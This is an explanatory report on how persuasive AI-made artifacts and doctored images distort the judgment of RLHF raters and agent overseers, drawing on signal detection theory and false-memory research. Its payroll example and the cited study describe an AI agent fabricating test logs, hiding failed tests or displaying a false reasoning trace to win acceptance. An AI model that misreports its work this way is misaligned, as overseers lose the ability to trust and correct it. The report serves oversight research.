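# How persuasive AI-made evidence distorts the judgment of human raters and overseers

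## How people judge AI systems by what the systems show them

People who train, test or supervise an AI system rarely see everything it did. They see a chat answer, a chart, a log of commands, a screenshot of a finished web page, or a report with citations. This report calls each of these an artifact, meaning something an AI system produced that a person may take as evidence about its work. A good artifact makes checking quicker, but a misleading one can cause a person to judge flawed work to be sound (a false acceptance) or sound work to be flawed (a false rejection).

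Factory inspectors and doctors reading X-rays make both errors too. With AI systems the errors can spread, because developers train models on human judgments, and one person's mistake can affect how a model answers everyone else. Human judgment also matters when experts assess how dangerous a model is, and when someone decides whether an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) should continue.

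### Ratings used in training

Most chat assistants learn part of their manner through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method. Developers start with a language model they have already trained to answer questions. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater, usually a paid worker, marks which one is better. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had its early raters use an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but used only which answer they preferred in training.

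Raters cannot score every answer a model will write during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. For two answers A and B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 percent chance that a rater will choose each one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually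 subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts too far from its starting point.

The formula contains no term for truth. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative, and that sometimes every answer in a comparison is wrong. The reward model learns whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, including features that nobody meant to reward. Known examples include a strong opening, length, formatting, and agreement with the user's existing beliefs.

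Optimization makes this worse because the reward model only approximates what raters want. A language model trained hard enough against it will find answers that score well without being better, a problem known as over-optimization. In 2022 Anthropic researchers split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains in the language model's score on that reward model no longer carried over to its score on the other. Lambert considers some over-optimization unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model.

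AI models now make many of these comparisons in place of people. In academic studies, the resulting data performs about as well as data from people. The leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, however, and outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI comparisons any of them uses.

### Assessments of danger

Developers also ask experts to probe a model for dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming. In biology, for instance, an expert may work with the model on a hazardous project and then judge whether its plans would succeed. These judgments can affect whether a developer considers a model dangerous. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for scarce human expertise in making novel chemical or biological weapons, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that had led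 to the same conclusion about an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, objected that most of the risk determination rested on the judgments of what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Formal tests are less helpful than they once were because models keep reaching the top scores. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the remaining evaluations as "largely vibe checks." Such evaluations can produce a less familiar error, in which a convincing artifact, such as a fluent but unworkable laboratory plan, makes a model seem more dangerous than it is.

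### Decisions to accept or stop an agent's work

An AI system's overseer is the person or model that decides whether to accept, correct or stop the system's work. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long did this by approving commands one at a time before the agent ran them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

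Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests to run a command but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published these numbers to justify making that check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose.

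People who approve fewer of an agent's steps by hand may still be paying close attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports another company study, in which experienced users let the agent run for longer but also interrupted it more often. They had moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble, which makes them depend more on what the agent displays.

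One reason people miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to give too little attention to information that contradicts it. Knowing that the machine is fallible does not reliably prevent this. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. After doing their own online research, the participants still grew more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

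### Three ways an artifact misleads

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a payroll program that miscalculates overtime. The agent reports success and attaches supporting evidence.

The attachment could be a fabricated log of tests that the agent never ran. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) deliberately created material of this kind in *Beyond Accuracy*. In one of their tasks, an assistant recommends a restaurant that is too expensive for the user's budget. The recommendation comes with a trace, a displayed account of the steps taken, which includes a claim that the assistant "specifically re-examined the budget evidence" and found the restaurant suitable, although no such check took place. A displayed trace may not match what the system did, and the only way to find out is to compare it with a record of the system's actions or run the tests again.

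An agent can mislead an overseer by showing only some of its real results. For example, it might run ten tests, four of which fail, and attach only the output of the six that passed. Confirming that this output is authentic does not reveal the failures, so the overseer has to ask how many tests there were and see all of the results.

The attachment may also be genuine but have no bearing on whether the claim is true. A real screenshot of the payroll page proves that the page loads, but it would look the same if the overtime figures were still wrong. Many traces have this weakness even when they are honest. Chen and colleagues call a trace "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence." The overseer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a payslip worked out by hand and compared with the program's output, because authenticating the screenshot or asking for more screenshots would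 not solve the problem.

One report can mislead in all of these ways at once. Distinguishing them is still useful because a safeguard against forgery doesn't protect against a real picture of the wrong thing.

### Leniency and poor discrimination

An overseer may let flawed work through because they can't see the flaws, or because they see signs of trouble but require more before objecting. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, distinguishes these two causes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists juries, medical diagnosis and industrial inspection among the theory's uses, and Chen and colleagues apply it to AI models that oversee other AI models.

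The theory supposes that every piece of work strikes the overseer as more or less suspicious, and that the overseer rejects whatever passes some cut-off. Flawed work looks more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Let H be the share of flawed work that the overseer rejects, and F the share of sound work that the overseer rejects. The rate of false acceptance is then 1 − H, and the rate of false rejection is F. The inverse normal function, z, turns a share into a distance in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. Two measures follow:

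d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) measures how far apart typical flawed work and typical sound work appear to the overseer. When d′ is zero, the overseer cannot tell them apart. The criterion (c) measures how strong the signs of a problem must be before the overseer rejects the work. The overseer leans toward accepting work when c is positive and toward rejecting it when c is negative.

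The numbers below are invented. They describe one reviewer who sees equal amounts of flawed and sound work under different conditions.

| What the reviewer sees | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain work | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Polished presentation | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1.66 | 0.58 | 76% |
| A fabricated log | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 70% |

Polish and the fabricated log both double the share of flawed work that the reviewer accepts, from 20 to 40 percent. With polish, the reviewer becomes more lenient and also rejects much less of the sound work, while sensitivity hardly changes. The log makes flawed work look more like sound work, so the reviewer is worse at telling them apart. The criterion, c, also rises a little with the log, to 0.29, because the theory measures it from the midpoint between the two groups, and that midpoint shifted when the groups moved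 closer together. The reviewer has not grown more trusting, since the cut-off stayed where it was relative to sound work and the share of sound work rejected, F, is still 0.20.

Asking the reviewer to be stricter would repair the damage done by polish. If the reviewer lowered the cut-off for rejecting work until H (the share of flawed work rejected) was back at 0.80, F (the share of sound work rejected) would return to about 0.21, almost exactly where it began. Strictness works badly against the fabricated log, because getting H back to 0.80 would mean rejecting 40 percent of all sound work. That reviewer needs better evidence, such as the original record of the agent's actions. Better evidence may do little for a reviewer who already sees the flaws but approves the work anyway.

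Other fields have had to distinguish between how much evidence people require and how well they can tell cases apart. Stanislaw and Todorov report that instructions to juries about reasonable doubt change jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Factory inspectors catch fewer faulty items later in a shift, usually because they require more evidence before rejecting an item. The remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from good ones.

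Accuracy cannot show which problem a reviewer has. According to notes on detection theory from the University of Birmingham, the share of correct judgments is 0.5 + (H − F)/2 when flawed and sound work are equally common. A reviewer with H = 0.43 and F = 0.03 scores 70 percent, the same as the reviewer misled by the log. Yet this reviewer's d′ of about 1.70 is as good as any in the table, and the criterion, about 1.03, is very lenient. Accuracy can also improve as oversight gets worse. If only one item in twenty is flawed, polish raises the invented reviewer's accuracy from 80 to about 90 percent while doubling the share of flaws the reviewer misses.

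Anthropic's permission figures have the same problem. A careful reviewer could approve 97 percent of commands if nearly all of them were harmless. In the experiment with paid testers, H was 0.136, but the company did not report F, the rate at which those testers rejected safe commands. Using the 3 percent rejection rate from ordinary use as F would give a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 1.5, which suggests that the testers were both poor at telling harmful commands from safe ones and very lenient. This is a rough guess, since the two rates come from different people in different circumstances. H alone is also not enough to tell whether testers late in a session had stopped reading the requests or had just become more willing to approve them.

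The measures assume that the overseer's impressions of flawed and sound work follow two normal distributions with the same spread. Accept-or-reject decisions cannot confirm this, and Stanislaw and Todorov explain that testing it takes graded ratings. If the assumption is wrong, d′ can change when only the cut-off has moved. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 also makes z infinite, so researchers with small samples have to adjust the counts first.

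Raters in RLHF differ somewhat because they pick the better of two answers, so they have no cut-off to move. If a rater has no prior leaning toward either answer, the share of correct picks depends only on sensitivity. It is about 88 percent at a d′ of 1.68 and 78 percent at 1.10. Polish cancels out when it improves both answers equally, but extra polish on the worse answer can lead the rater to choose it, and the reward model is then trained on that mistake.

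## Doctored photographs and videos that changed what people remembered

Psychologists studied fabricated pictures well before AI could make them. Much of this research grew out of concerns about courts and psychotherapy, where much can depend on what someone remembers. In a typical experiment, researchers who know what happened to a person show them a false picture of the event and measure how much their account changes to match it. An overseer who approves an agent's work partly from memory could be influenced in the same way.

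### Childhood events that never happened

In 2002 the psychologist Kimberley Wade and three colleagues obtained childhood photographs of 20 adults from their relatives, who indicated that none of the 20 had ever ridden in a hot-air balloon. The researchers then pasted an image of each person as a child into a picture of a balloon's basket. Over three interviews, the participants looked at the fake alongside genuine photographs and tried to recall each event. The interviewers used guided imagery, in which people concentrate on a scene and picture what they might have seen and felt. By the end, ten of the 20 had reported some memory of the ride. Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues (2004), in *True Photographs and False Memories*, report that six of the ten had partial false memories and four had complete ones.

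Everyone in that experiment saw a fake photograph, so the result can't separate the effect of the photograph from that of the repeated interviews. In 2005 Maryanne Garry and Wade compared the doctored photograph with a short written description of the ride, and the description produced more false memories. Wade, Garry and colleagues (2010), in *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*, explain that a description leaves people free to imagine the ride and fill it in from their own knowledge. A photograph already shows what the balloon looked like and who was in it. The review article *When Photographs Create False Memories* likewise concludes that photographs might sometimes constrain imagination.

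The 2010 experiment makes it less certain that words create false memories better than pictures do. Wade and colleagues gave 53 people both kinds of evidence, a few days apart, and varied which came first. By the third interview, people who had started with the description reported more false images and memories. But the advantage Garry and Wade had found for descriptions did not reappear at the first interview, when each group had seen only one kind of evidence. Garry and Wade's description had named the person's hometown, which may explain the difference. Nobody in either group reported any false detail before the guided imagery began.

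Even a real photograph can contribute to a false memory. Lindsay and colleagues asked 45 students to remember three school events, two real and one invented. The invented event was a prank in first or second grade, in which the student put Slime, a toy gel, in the teacher's desk. About half the students also received their real class photograph from that year. After a week of trying to remember, 65 percent of the students with the photograph appeared to remember the prank, compared with 23 percent of those without it.

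The class photograph, like the screenshot in the payroll example, was authentic but irrelevant to whether the prank took place. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that the photograph made the story seem more authoritative and helped students speculate about details, such as which classmate had been their accomplice.

### False confessions and false witness statements

People expect to have forgotten much of their childhood. In *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, Nash and Wade (2008) tested whether fake evidence could change people's beliefs about something they had done the same day. They filmed 30 students at the University of Warwick betting fake money on quiz questions. Students took money from the bank when a green tick on the screen marked their answer correct, and paid money back when a red cross marked it wrong. The researchers then replaced a tick with a cross in a short piece of the footage,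 so that the student appeared to take money when they should have paid it back.

Two or three hours later, an experimenter accused each student of taking the money. Half saw the doctored clip, and the rest only heard that there was video evidence. All 30 signed a confession. Everyone who saw the clip signed at the first request, compared with 11 of the 15 who only heard about it.

People may sign a confession just to end an awkward conversation, so Nash and Wade also measured belief in private. A member of the research team posed as another participant in the waiting room, asked what had happened, and secretly recorded the answer. Judges classified how fully each student believed the accusation. Of the students who saw the clip, ten fully believed they had taken the money and five thought they might have. Of those who only heard about the clip, nine fully believed they had taken the money,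 one thought it possible, and five did not believe it.

A second experiment, with 30 new students, used a less plausible accusation, that the student had wrongly taken money three times. Eleven of the 15 who saw the doctored footage fully believed they had done it, compared with two of the 15 who were only told about the footage. When those who thought they might have done it are included, the totals are 13 and nine, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first experiment nobody who saw the video remained unconvinced, whereas in the second the video's clearest effect was on how many students were certain of their guilt. With only 15 people in each group, both results are imprecise. Nash and Wade also had no group that was accused without any mention of a video, so they could not measure the effect of the accusation alone.

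A later Warwick experiment comes closer to the position of overseers, who judge work done by someone or something else. In 2010 Wade and two colleagues seated 60 people, one at a time, beside a member of the research team posing as another gambler. They doctored the footage to make this neighbor appear to cheat, then asked each participant to sign a witness statement, but only if they had seen the cheating. The University of Warwick's *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts* reports that nearly 40 percent of people who saw the fake footage signed at the first request, and another 10 percent at the second. The rate was 10 percent among people who only heard that a video existed, and about 5 percent among those who heard the accusation with no mention of a video.

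The last two figures probably count only the first request. *Encouraging eyewitnesses to falsely corroborate allegations* (Wright, Nash and Wade, 2015) puts the overall signing rate in the 2010 experiment at 28 percent, or about 17 people. About ten of them had seen the fake video, so about seven of the 40 people who had not seen it also signed. On this reading, seeing the video roughly tripled the signing rate, a smaller difference than the university's figures suggest.

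Wright and colleagues repeated the procedure with 72 people and varied the experimenter's manner. She made friendly small talk with some participants and gave others cold, one-word replies. After two requests, 53 percent had signed a statement that they had seen the cheating. Showing the doctored video, instead of only describing it, raised the odds of signing about threefold, and so did friendliness. Seven of the 38 signers also invented details, such as noticing the neighbor "scooping up a lot of money."

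### AI-edited images and deepfake films

These researchers had to alter each picture or video by hand, but Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) used AI tools in *Synthetic Human Memories*. In their study, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 200 people looked at 24 unedited images for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. They were then shown a second set of visuals in four groups of 50. The first group saw the same images again. The second saw versions in which AI had changed 12 of the images, for instance by adding a military vehicle or altering the time of day. The third saw five-second AI videos of the original images, and the fourth saw AI videos of the edited ones. All participants then answered questions about the originals, such as whether a bride had been smiling, and could choose "unsure."

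People who saw the unedited images twice gave an average of 2.3 wrong answers to the 12 questions that mattered, and the researchers counted these answers as false memories. People who saw videos of the unedited images averaged 2.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The average was 3.8 for people who saw the edited images (1.67 times the first group's average) and 4.6 for people who saw videos of the edited images (2.05 times). This last group was also 1.19 times as confident in its wrong answers as the first group. Turning the edited images into videos did not raise the number of wrong answers by a statistically significant amount, but it did significantly reduce the number of correct ones, from 6.5 to 5.3.

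Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Face/Off*, presented 436 people with invented film remakes mixed with real ones such as *Carrie*. For the invented remakes, some participants saw deepfakes, videos in which AI had put one actor's face on another's body, and others read short descriptions. The magazine Dazed lists the invented remakes as Will Smith in *The Matrix*, Brad Pitt in *The Shining*, Charlize Theron in *Captain Marvel* and Chris Pratt in *Indiana Jones*. On average, 49 percent of participants falsely remembered a fake remake, and the deepfakes were no more effective than the text.

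Seeing a video convinced the Warwick students far more than hearing that one existed. This doesn't contradict Murphy and colleagues' result, because the two studies made different comparisons. The Warwick students who didn't see the video were told only that it existed, while Murphy and colleagues' readers were given a description of the false film itself. Text that supplies the same content as a video may work as well as the video does.

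### How an image can pass for a memory

Psychologists usually explain these results through source monitoring, the process of working out where a thought or mental image came from. When a scene comes to mind, people judge whether they lived through it, imagined it or saw it somewhere else, partly by how familiar and detailed it seems. A false picture can mislead this judgment by making the event feel familiar or by supplying details that people later mistake for their own recollection. People can also take the picture as credible proof that the event happened, and so accept a vaguer impression as a memory than they normally would.

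Nash, Wade and Brewer (2009), in *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*, designed an experiment to separate these three influences. They filmed 60 people watching a research assistant perform simple actions and then copying them. Two days later, each person watched a series of clips that included two actions they had neither seen nor performed in the first session, such as saluting or clapping. Each group of participants saw a different version of these clips:

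- Some saw themselves apparently watching the assistant perform the action. This version offered familiarity, matching detail and apparent proof.
- Others saw only the assistant, in the same room. Here the action was familiar and the details matched their memory of the session, but nothing showed that they had been present.
- The rest saw a stranger performing the action in a different room, so the clip could make the action familiar and do little else.

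After a short puzzle, participants rated their belief that they had performed each action and their memory of doing so. Even clips of a stranger raised both ratings, which suggests that familiarity had some effect. Clips of the assistant raised them no more than clips of the stranger did, so the extra visual detail made no measurable difference. Clips in which participants saw themselves had effects more than 1.2 standard deviations above either alternative. Nash and colleagues conclude that credibility was the main influence and familiarity a lesser one, but they allow that detail may matter more for distant events or after longer delays.

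In signal detection terms, familiarity lowers sensitivity by making a false event harder to tell from a real one, while credibility lowers the standard an impression must meet before someone accepts it as a memory. The analogy is loose because Nash and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity (d′) or criterion (c).

### Beliefs, guesses and memories

Researchers in this field have counted quite different things as evidence that a picture worked, so their headline rates are not comparable.

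| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Rate with the image or video | Rate in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon ride, 2002 | Mental images or memories of the ride | 50% | No comparison group |
| Lindsay and colleagues | Memories of the prank | 65% | 23% without the class photograph |
| Nash and Wade, one false act | Full belief in one's own guilt | 67% | 60% when people only heard of a video |
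| Nash and Wade, three false acts | Full belief in one's own guilt | 73% | 13% when people only heard of a video |
| Witness statements, 2010 | Signing the statement | About 50% | About 18% in the other two groups together |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, videos of edited images | Wrong answers about the original images | 39% | 19% with unedited images |

Researchers disagree about how to classify people who picture a false event without claiming to remember it. Many studies have counted them as having partial false memories. Lindsay and colleagues asked their students how strongly they felt they were reliving and remembering the prank, and how sure they were that it had happened. Students who reported only mental images answered more like students who reported nothing than like students who reported memories. Lindsay and colleagues therefore argue that mental images alone should not count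 as false memories. Leaving out partial false memories lowers the rate in the balloon experiment from 50 to 20 percent. The effect doesn't disappear entirely under this stricter standard, since the 65 percent who remembered the prank had already met it.

Another dispute is over whether people remember a false event or only believe it happened. When the person in the waiting room asked one of Nash and Wade's students whether they remembered taking the money, the student answered, "No, but I've looked at the video." That student had drawn a sensible conclusion from false evidence and would have good reason to drop it on learning that the video was fake. But someone who seems to remember the event can no longer use their own memory as an independent check on the video. In its account of the witness experiment, the University of Warwick blurs this distinction by treating a signature as a sign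 that the person believed the video over their own eyes.

Wrong answers are a weak measure of false memory too. In the MIT study, people who saw only unedited images got 19 percent of the questions wrong through ordinary forgetting or guessing. Compared with that group, people who saw edited images gave about 1.5 more wrong answers out of 12, and people who saw videos of the edited images gave about 2.4 more. Some of these extra errors may have been guesses. A person who has forgotten whether the bride was smiling might answer from the picture they saw most recently, without any feeling of remembering it.

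The experiment with simple actions gives better evidence that memory itself can change, because Nash and colleagues asked about belief and memory separately. Within minutes of seeing themselves in the doctored clips, many participants rated their memory of the false actions 7 or 8 on a scale from 1 (no memory) to 8 (a clear and detailed memory).

### Warnings and labels

In the experiments below, labels saying that a picture was fake sometimes weakened its influence but never clearly removed it. This suggests that a picture's influence doesn't depend entirely on people believing it is genuine.

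Nash, in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, showed 203 British adults one of three versions of a photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay. Some saw the original, with its cheering crowd. Others saw a doctored version with protest placards, riot police and a worried-looking runner. The rest saw the doctored version with a prominent notice that it was photoshopped. He then removed the picture and asked how many of every thousand spectators had come to protest. The median answers were 5 for the original, 35 for the doctored version and 10 for the doctored version with the notice.

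The difference between the two doctored versions was not statistically significant, although those medians make the notice look effective. People who saw the notice still gave significantly higher estimates than people who saw the original. They are unlikely to have missed the notice, because 27 of 32 volunteers in a separate check could repeat its gist.

Nash then ran two experiments with a photograph of the 2011 royal wedding. Instead of a notice, he used an obvious fake, with objects of the wrong size and a police motorcycle that had no front wheel. The obvious fake also raised people's estimates of the number of protesters. Across all three experiments, convincing fakes raised the estimates by 0.70 standard deviations and obvious fakes by 0.50. This means that a person who saw a convincing fake would give a higher estimate than a person who saw the original about 69 percent of the time.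 For an obvious fake, the figure is about 64 percent. If the fakes had no effect, it would be 50 percent.

Nash concludes that making a fake obvious did not reliably reduce its influence, but the results don't rule out a substantial reduction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from zero to 0.40, and a difference of 0.40 would be more than half of the convincing fakes' effect. Both kinds of fake raised estimates of the number of protesters and arrests but hardly changed most other answers, such as how likely people were to attend a similar event.

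Deepfakes have produced similar results. Clark and Lewandowsky report three experiments in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* gives the total number of participants as 673. Participants watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to a crime or a moral transgression, and some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. An earlier version of the paper, *Seeing is Believing*, describes one of the videos, in which a fictional local politician talks quietly over a glass of wine in a noisy bar. Most participants relied on the video when they answered questions about the person's guilt, even after a warning. Some may have done so because the politician was fictional and they knew nothing else about him.

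Labels did better in an experiment that tested whether people remembered which videos were fake. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024), 204 people watched real and deepfake videos of President Biden, each correctly labeled as real or fake. They later classified 93.8 percent of the deepfakes and 84.2 percent of the real videos correctly. However, a person can remember that a video was fake and still be influenced by what it showed.

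PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe that deepfakes of politicians were real, but did not repair the damage to the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, though not because of the fact-checks. Media literacy warnings had almost no effect.

General warnings also leave people to find the fake themselves. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British experiment in which participants had to pick out the one deepfake among five videos. Only 21.6 percent succeeded, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. People who watched only authentic videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people whose set included a deepfake.

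In the MIT study, everyone's second set of images carried an "AI-enhanced" label, yet the edited images still led to more wrong answers. The study had no unlabeled group for comparison, so it can't show whether the label helped.

### Reviewing a work session from memory

None of these experiments involved someone supervising an AI agent, but some of the situations are similar. Suppose a developer watches some of an agent's tests run in the morning while doing other work. In the afternoon, the agent sends a completion report with a screenshot full of green ticks. A developer who relies on memory to decide whether the tests passed is like the Warwick witnesses, who sat beside the supposed cheat but were busy with their own screens.

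Even a short gap between the session and the report can make false evidence more convincing. In *Delay and déjà vu* (2013), researchers falsely accused people of cheating on a driving test and showed some of them a fake video or photograph of it. People were more likely to believe the accusation if they saw the evidence after a delay of only nine minutes. Repeating the evidence also had more effect with a short delay. An overseer might meet the same false claim several times in a day, in a progress update, a screenshot and a final report. The film experiment suggests that a written summary could be as misleading as a picture.

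Other parts of the research apply less well to overseers. The false childhood memories developed over about a week in which interviewers encouraged people to imagine the events. At Warwick, an experimenter made the accusation in person and asked for a signature up to twice, and her manner affected the results as much as the video did. A report on a screen doesn't usually apply this kind of pressure, so the rates from these experiments are a poor guide to how often an overseer would misremember a session.

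The errors in the Warwick experiments were also of the less worrying kind, because the fake videos made innocent people look guilty, which corresponds to false rejection. A misleading completion report would more often make failed work look successful. The Warwick researchers did not test whether fake evidence of good conduct can make witnesses forget misconduct they saw. The MIT study comes closer to testing this, because some of its edits removed things that people had seen earlier, but its main results combine removals with additions and other changes.

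Students at Warwick also could not check their memories against the untouched footage, and people in the MIT study could not go back to the first set of images. A developer can often open the original log or rerun the tests, so their memory matters much less. It matters more when the session left no complete record or nobody has time to read it. An overseer who never watched the session has no memory of it to distort, although a picture can still make a claim about the work seem more believable.

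## Photographs, brain scans and graphs that made claims more believable

A genuine picture can affect someone's judgment without changing what they remember. Many pictures only illustrate the text beside them, like a stock photograph above a news story or a bar chart that repeats a number from the paragraph below. Psychologists call such pictures nonprobative because they have no bearing on whether a claim is true. Between 2008 and 2014, three groups of researchers reported that nonprobative pictures made people more willing to believe the accompanying text. Only one of the three findings has held up reasonably well, and that effect is small.

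### Photographs beside trivia claims

Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, showed students the names of celebrities, half of them obscure, and asked them to judge quickly whether a claim about each one was true or false. For some students the claim was "This famous person is alive," and for others it was "This famous person is dead." Half the names came with a photograph of the person at work. The photographs made students more likely to answer "true" to either claim, even though a photograph of someone at a podium might suggest that the person is alive. The researchers called this effect truthiness, a word the comedian Stephen Colbert uses for truth that comes from the gut.

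The effect was clearest for names the students didn't know. It also appeared with difficult trivia, such as the claim that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches, which was shown with a picture of macadamia nuts. Across the four experiments, after accounting for other factors, the added material explained 5 to 19 percent of the remaining variation in students' tendency to answer "true".

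Those percentages make the effect sound larger than it is. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (2015), Newman, Garry and colleagues repeated the trivia test with three online samples of just over 200 people each. On average, a related photograph moved the criterion (c) by 0.16 toward answering "true." For someone guessing, a shift of that size would raise the share of "true" answers from 50 to about 56 percent. People accepted more claims, both true and false, but the photographs had no consistent effect on how well they told the two apart (sensitivity, or d′). This resembles the invented reviewer who became more lenient when the work looked polished.

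King-Nyberg (2025), in *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, ran six preregistered experiments with about 1,750 people in total. In the last experiment, people who judged each claim as they saw it called 58 percent of claims true with a photograph and 54 percent without one. The average effect for this standard procedure was 0.21 standard deviations, excluding one of the six experiments, which found no significant effect. Including it would lower the average to about 0.19.

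*A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words* (Pulm, Gast and Rummel, 2024) found no bias toward judging claims true, either immediately or after 48 hours, whereas *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) had reported a bias lasting two days. But the 2024 study had only 98 participants, and King-Nyberg calculated that the standard procedure needs about 255 for a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of the usual size. King-Nyberg also warns that researchers may not have published experiments that found no effect, which would make the typical published effect of about 0.20 too high.

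A difference of four percentage points hardly matters to one person reading one claim, but it could matter more in RLHF, where training can amplify a small but consistent preference among raters.

### Ease mistaken for truth

The leading explanation of truthiness is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. A picture of macadamia nuts brings related thoughts to mind, so a claim about the nuts feels easier to grasp. People then mistake this ease for a sign that the claim is familiar or true.

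Repetition probably works in a similar way. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, collected 182 studies of people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they see it again. King-Nyberg's experiments tested both repetition and photographs, with some participants reading every claim once before judging any. In two of the experiments, these participants called 73 or 74 percent of the claims true, compared with 56 percent for people seeing the claims for the first time. Photographs added only three or four percentage points. A repeated assurance may therefore persuade an overseer more than a picture shown with it.

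Another possible explanation, besides fluency, is that people search a photograph for reasons to believe the claim. One volunteer, thinking aloud for Newman and colleagues, accepted the macadamia claim because the nuts "kind of look like peaches." Trust in photographs themselves may also contribute, but it can't fully explain the effect. In one of the 2012 experiments, half the students read a few descriptive words in place of each photograph, such as the person's hair color and occupation, and the words increased "true" answers about as much as the photographs did.

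The 2015 experiments are the best support for the fluency account, because they show that the effect of photographs depends on contrast with the other claims a person sees. People who saw related photographs with some claims and none with others believed the illustrated claims more. Unrelated photographs, such as a lizard beside a claim about thermometers, made people believe the illustrated claims less, provided that all the photographs they saw were unrelated. In the last two experiments, with 301 people each, every participant saw a related photograph with every claim, an unrelated photograph with every claim, or no photographs, and the photographs made no measurable difference. The estimated effect of related photographs was −0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.07.

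King-Nyberg suggests that this design may have been too weak to detect a small effect. The interval includes small effects, but even its upper end is less than half the 0.16 found when people saw both kinds of item. Fluency would explain the difference, because a claim can only seem unusually easy to process if other claims seem harder.

In *When photos backfire*, Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) tested the fluency explanation in another way, using claims that one commodity would rise more in price than another. A picture of the first commodity made people more likely to accept the claim, while a picture of the second made them less likely to. Both pictures were relevant to the sentence, so relevance alone cannot account for the result. The fluency explanation is that a picture of the second commodity draws attention to the wrong part of the comparison and makes the sentence harder to follow.

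If the contrast between illustrated and plain claims matters this much, an agent that attached a picture to every report might gain little from the pictures. A rater choosing between an illustrated answer and a plain one would see that contrast, although none of these experiments tested such a choice.

### Brain scans

In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave 156 students three short articles about invented brain studies, each with a flaw in its reasoning. One article argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph of the same result and one with text alone. Students rated the reasoning highest when the article had a brain image, and no higher with a bar graph than with text alone.

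McCabe and Castel then compared brain images with equally colorful maps of brain activity that looked less like a brain. The 128 students gave the brain images higher ratings, but the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. In a third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article called "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals." Those who also saw a brain image agreed more with the conclusion that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector. The effects in the three experiments were between 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations. McCabe and Castel thought that a brain image appealed to people because it seemed to give an abstract mental process a physical basis.

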